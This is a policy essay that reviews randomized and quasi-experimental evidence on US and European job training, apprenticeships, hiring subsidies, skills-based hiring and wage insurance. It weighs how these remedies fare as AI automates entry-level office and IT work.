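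Most of the later results come from summaries by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that helped fund some of the follow-ups. Arnold Ventures reports that Year Up's gain was $8,251 in the seventh year and showed no sign of shrinking. Project QUEST's gain lasted longest, but the study followed only 410 people in San Antonio, and the results for years 13 and 14 could be due to chance (Arnold Ventures' *Project QUEST*, 2024).

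The Per Scholas training program raised earnings by 14 to 15 percent in years 7 and 8, but the gains in years 9 and 10 were too small to distinguish from chance (Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, 2025). Between years 8 and 10, average earnings rose 20 percent in the comparison group and 9 percent in the group offered training. Some people may have taken longer to reach similar jobs without the program. Even so, those offered training earned about $42,000 more in total over the ten years.

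These programs mainly helped people get better jobs rather than more work. Their effects on employment rates mostly faded, while the earnings gains continued. Two years after people joined the WorkAdvance trial, about 45 percent of those offered a place had their current or latest job in the target industry, compared with 21 percent of those not offered one. A cashier needs to make this kind of move. The programs also teach skills that many firms can use, and individual employers have little reason to pay for such training.

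Screening cannot explain the difference in earnings, because both groups had passed it, but it limits whom the results apply to. Per Scholas accepted people with a high-school diploma or equivalent, and 63 percent of those in the later trial had some education beyond high school. A program open to everyone might achieve less.

The results of training also depend on which jobs it prepares people for. The WorkAdvance site that trained people for pest control and environmental cleanup had almost no effect on earnings, probably because those industries paid little more than the alternatives. Three newer health-care training programs produced no detectable gains within three years. Katz and colleagues note that these programs aimed at lower-paid jobs than Project QUEST did, and that people offered a place received little more training than the comparison group.

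Evaluators also disagree about the successes. The US Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse cast doubt on Project QUEST and Year Up, but Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* argues that the Clearinghouse applied arbitrary rules and left out newer reports with better long-term results.

### How exposed those jobs are now

The trials measured how well training worked when employers wanted people for these jobs, so they cannot show how well the same courses would work today. WorkAdvance enrolled its participants between 2011 and 2013, and their tenth year was over by mid-2023, so AI probably explains little of the decline in Per Scholas's results.

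Per Scholas trained people as help-desk or IT field technicians. Burning Glass Institute and NPower's *Redesigning Early-Career Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026) scored the skills in 52 technology jobs by how easily AI could automate them. Help-desk associates were among the most exposed and field service technicians, who repair equipment in person, were among the least, so people who took the same course could now have very different prospects.

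Office training has a similar problem. The Boston program prepared people for clerical and medical-office jobs and raised their earnings by at least 27 percent in the second year. Medical secretaries are highly exposed to AI and have little capacity to cope with losing their jobs, according to the index in the previous section. Year Up, which had the largest gains in the table, trains people for IT and financial operations, where AI can also do much of the work. Nursing, Project QUEST's main field, is safer because much of it is physical.

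Good training programs can change what they teach and still raise earnings. Per Scholas moved from computer repair in the early 2000s to a wider range of IT skills in the 2010s, and both versions raised earnings. Per Scholas' *AI is redefining entry-level tech roles* reports that more of the program's graduates found a first job in 2025 than in any earlier year. But this is the provider's own count, not a placement rate, so it could rise simply because more people took the course.

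A new curriculum may not be enough if employers stop considering beginners. In four discussions with employers, training providers and funders in November 2025, Burning Glass Institute and NPower heard that companies unsure how AI would change their work were choosing to hire experienced workers. NPower trains people for technology jobs, so it has an interest in promoting better training, but this finding points to a limit of training.

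### Federal grants for short courses

Since July 2026, low-income Americans have been able to use federal Pell grants for job courses as short as eight weeks. Previously, a course had to last at least 15 weeks and 600 hours. The new grants, called Workforce Pell, could help workers who cannot afford a year or more of college.

The program has started slowly. By the end of June, only 12 states had set out how colleges could apply, and many courses did not meet the requirements (Nadworny, 2026, *'Workforce Pell' kicks off, but colleges find that few programs qualify*). The first approvals were for an emergency medical technician course in Iowa and a medical assistant course in Indiana (Hollingsworth, 2026, *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training*). By October, five Texas community colleges had approval for courses including power-line work, welding, machining,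 heating and air conditioning, and drawing blood (Dey, 2026, *Texas students can use Workforce Pell for job training*).

Most of these courses lead to physical work that language models cannot do, although colleges have also sought approval for IT support courses. Pay varies widely. Phlebotomists, who draw blood, and pharmacy technicians earn a little over $43,000 a year, about as much as customer-service representatives. Courses for these jobs could make up for lost entry-level office jobs without leading to better-paid work.

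To qualify, a course must prepare people for well-paid jobs in high demand. At least 70 percent of its students must finish, and at least 70 percent of those who finish must find work within six months. Meeting the job-placement requirement is weak evidence that a course helps. In the Per Scholas trial, 75 percent of the comparison group had jobs in the third year without the program, so a course that taught nothing might meet the requirement if it enrolled similar people. A course could also meet it by turning away applicants who were likely to struggle.

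Workforce Pell's placement rule will become stricter in 2028, when only jobs related to the course, or comparable jobs that are skilled, well paid or in demand, will count as placements (Whiteboard Advisors' *ED Publishes Final Workforce Pell Regulations*). A separate test compares graduates' earnings with benchmarks and limits tuition accordingly (WCET's *Workforce Pell Final Rules*). Neither test measures what the same people would have earned without the course. Past placements may also be a poor guide to future hiring in jobs that AI is changing quickly.

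Training can cost students wages as well as tuition. Hollingsworth describes a 26-year-old bartender in North Carolina who halved her working hours to take an eight-week nursing assistant course. The registration fee was $255. If she normally earned $600 a week, she would have lost $2,400 in wages, more than nine times the fee.

### Apprenticeships

An apprentice earns a wage while she learns, so she does not have to give up paid work to train. Her employer can recover the cost of teaching her by paying her less for several years.

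A 2012 evaluation of registered apprenticeships in ten US states, by the research company Mathematica, found that apprentices earned about $6,600 more in the sixth year after enrolling than similar people who had not taken part, and about $5,800 more in the ninth. The estimates came from comparing people who had completed different amounts of an apprenticeship, not from a randomized trial, so some of the difference may be because those who stayed were more capable or had better employers.

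Fewer than 35 percent of US apprentices complete their programs, according to a commonly cited Labor Department figure. Some leave because they have learned enough to get a better job, but others because they cannot live on the starting wage or their employer runs out of work.

Workforce Pell could reduce the cost of apprenticeships by paying for the classes. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Opportunities and Flexibilities for Registered Apprenticeship Sponsors to Utilize Workforce Pell* (2026) explains that a program can divide its classes into several eligible courses and count some learning on the job. The classes must still go through an eligible college and meet the same requirements as other courses.

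Most US apprenticeships are in construction and other trades, but some are in technology and office work. Burning Glass Institute and NPower examined 30 technology apprenticeships and recommend spending less time on tasks that AI can do and more on judging its output. That might restore some of the learning that beginners lose when AI does the easy tasks, though nobody has yet tested this.

### Paying employers to hire beginners

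A wage subsidy can address both too few openings and too little training. In the invented example above, no employer would pay $6,000 to train a call-center representative, even though the training would pay for itself in six months. The government could pay instead, but if better AI took over the work she trained for after three months, half the money would be wasted.

Much of a subsidy can also go to employers for people they would have hired anyway. Suppose a call center plans to hire 19 people, and a subsidy of $2,400 per recruit leads it to hire 21. The government pays $50,400 for two extra jobs, or $25,200 each.

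The main US hiring subsidy of recent decades, the Work Opportunity Tax Credit, typically gave employers up to $2,400 for hiring someone from a disadvantaged group, such as long-term welfare recipients. Its authorization expired at the end of 2025. The economist Sarah Hamersma found that in Wisconsin the credit produced at most small employment gains, which did not last.

European subsidies have had better results. In 2009, during the financial crisis, France cut the cost of hiring low-paid workers for firms with fewer than ten employees. Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon found that employment rose quickly and that savings on benefits covered most or all of the cost. They say this was partly because the subsidy was temporary and unexpected, so employers could not delay hiring until it began. A permanent subsidy would have cost much more per job. The French approach therefore suits a recession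 better than a long decline in entry-level work.

Sweden's experience is more relevant to a long decline. The country cut payroll taxes for young workers from 2007 and kept the cut for several years. Saez, Schoefer and Seim found that youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Employment also stayed higher among workers who had become too old for the tax cut, and among young people after the government repealed it. Subsidized first jobs may have led to later ones, but employers may also have become used to hiring young people.

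In November 2025, the British government promised to fully fund six-month jobs for people aged 18 to 21 who had been on benefits and looking for work for 18 months. The program was due to start in some areas in spring 2026. A similar program, the Future Jobs Fund, offered six-month jobs after the financial crisis. A government evaluation found that two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to have an unsubsidized job than similar people who did not take part.

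Firms receive these subsidies for any eligible hire, whether or not the worker learns anything. The tax and subsidy described in the section on learning would instead encourage firms to create new tasks for people, and governments could also fund AI designed to assist workers. Subsidizing training directly is simpler than either, but an inspector would find it hard to tell whether a supervisor had trained a worker well or only signed the forms.

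### Dropping degree requirements

Employers could open some jobs at little cost by judging applicants on their skills instead of requiring a degree, and many have announced that they will. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a study from the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, examined whether these announcements changed whom employers hired.

The annual number of roles for which employers dropped degree requirements rose about fourfold between 2014 and 2023. Researchers studied hiring in a sample of 11,300 of these roles (Korn Ferry's *Skills-Based Hiring*). For every 100 postings that no longer required a degree, employers hired fewer than four additional workers without one (the CHRO Association's *Six Steps to Refocus Your Skill-Based Hiring*). A third of the companies accounted for almost all of the increase. Another 45 percent changed their policy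 but made no real change in whom they hired, and 18 percent hired more workers without degrees for a while but did not sustain the increase (Academica's *Skill-based hiring lags behind policy changes*).

After employers removed degree requirements from job advertisements, many hiring managers went back to preferring graduates because they did not know how to assess skills. They may have missed good employees, because workers without degrees were 20 percent more likely than graduates to stay with their employer.

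The study covers hiring up to 2023, before AI agents came into use. Employers may now be even less willing to risk hiring someone without a degree, since AI makes it easy to send out many polished applications. A cashier also gains little if an insurer drops its degree requirement but asks for more experience instead.

Work samples and supervised trial periods would give managers better evidence of what applicants can do, but more certificates might not. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports a count of nearly 1.1 million credentials in the United States and cites an estimate that only about 12 percent of credentials bring significant wage gains that holders would not otherwise have received.

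Banning noncompete agreements for hourly workers, as Oregon did, has a better record of helping people change employers. But the Federal Trade Commission gave up on a nationwide ban in September 2025, and a ban helps only if another employer is hiring.

### When there are too few openings

Training can look successful in a trial even if it creates no jobs. Suppose 100 people apply for 60 office jobs, and a program trains 20 of them so well that all 20 are hired. The other 80 compete for the remaining 40 jobs. Everyone in the trained group would find work, compared with half of the others, but the number of people in work would still be 60.

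Katz and colleagues cite an experiment in France, where Crépon and others varied how many young job seekers in each area received help finding work. Those who got help took jobs from others in areas with high unemployment, but not where unemployment was low. Katz and colleagues argue that sectoral training should do less harm because it sends people into growing fields, and because anyone the trainees displace from a skilled job probably has other good options.

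That argument is convincing for nursing but much less so for call centers, where employment is falling. Training could still change who gets the remaining jobs there. If a program helps a cashier get a job that would otherwise have gone to a graduate with better alternatives, it has helped the cashier move up even though total employment is the same.

If AI leaves few entry-level jobs, governments might do better to give people money than to train them. An $8,000 payment keeps its value whatever happens to the job market, while an $8,000 course is worth little if nobody hires its graduates. But the Per Scholas results, a gain of $42,000 over ten years, suggest that training would still roughly cover its cost if AI eliminated four-fifths of the benefit. This assumes that the gains do not come at other workers' expense.

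The choice also depends on age. A 19-year-old has decades to benefit from a skill, and cash alone would not give her a work history. A secretary who loses her job at 58 may benefit more from wage insurance than from a course. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference in pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. Hyman, Kovak and Leive studied a US program that offered it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Eligible workers found new jobs sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the program paid for itself.

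Wage insurance pays only people who find another job. If AI and robots could do most of the work open to beginners, many people would need support that did not depend on being hired.
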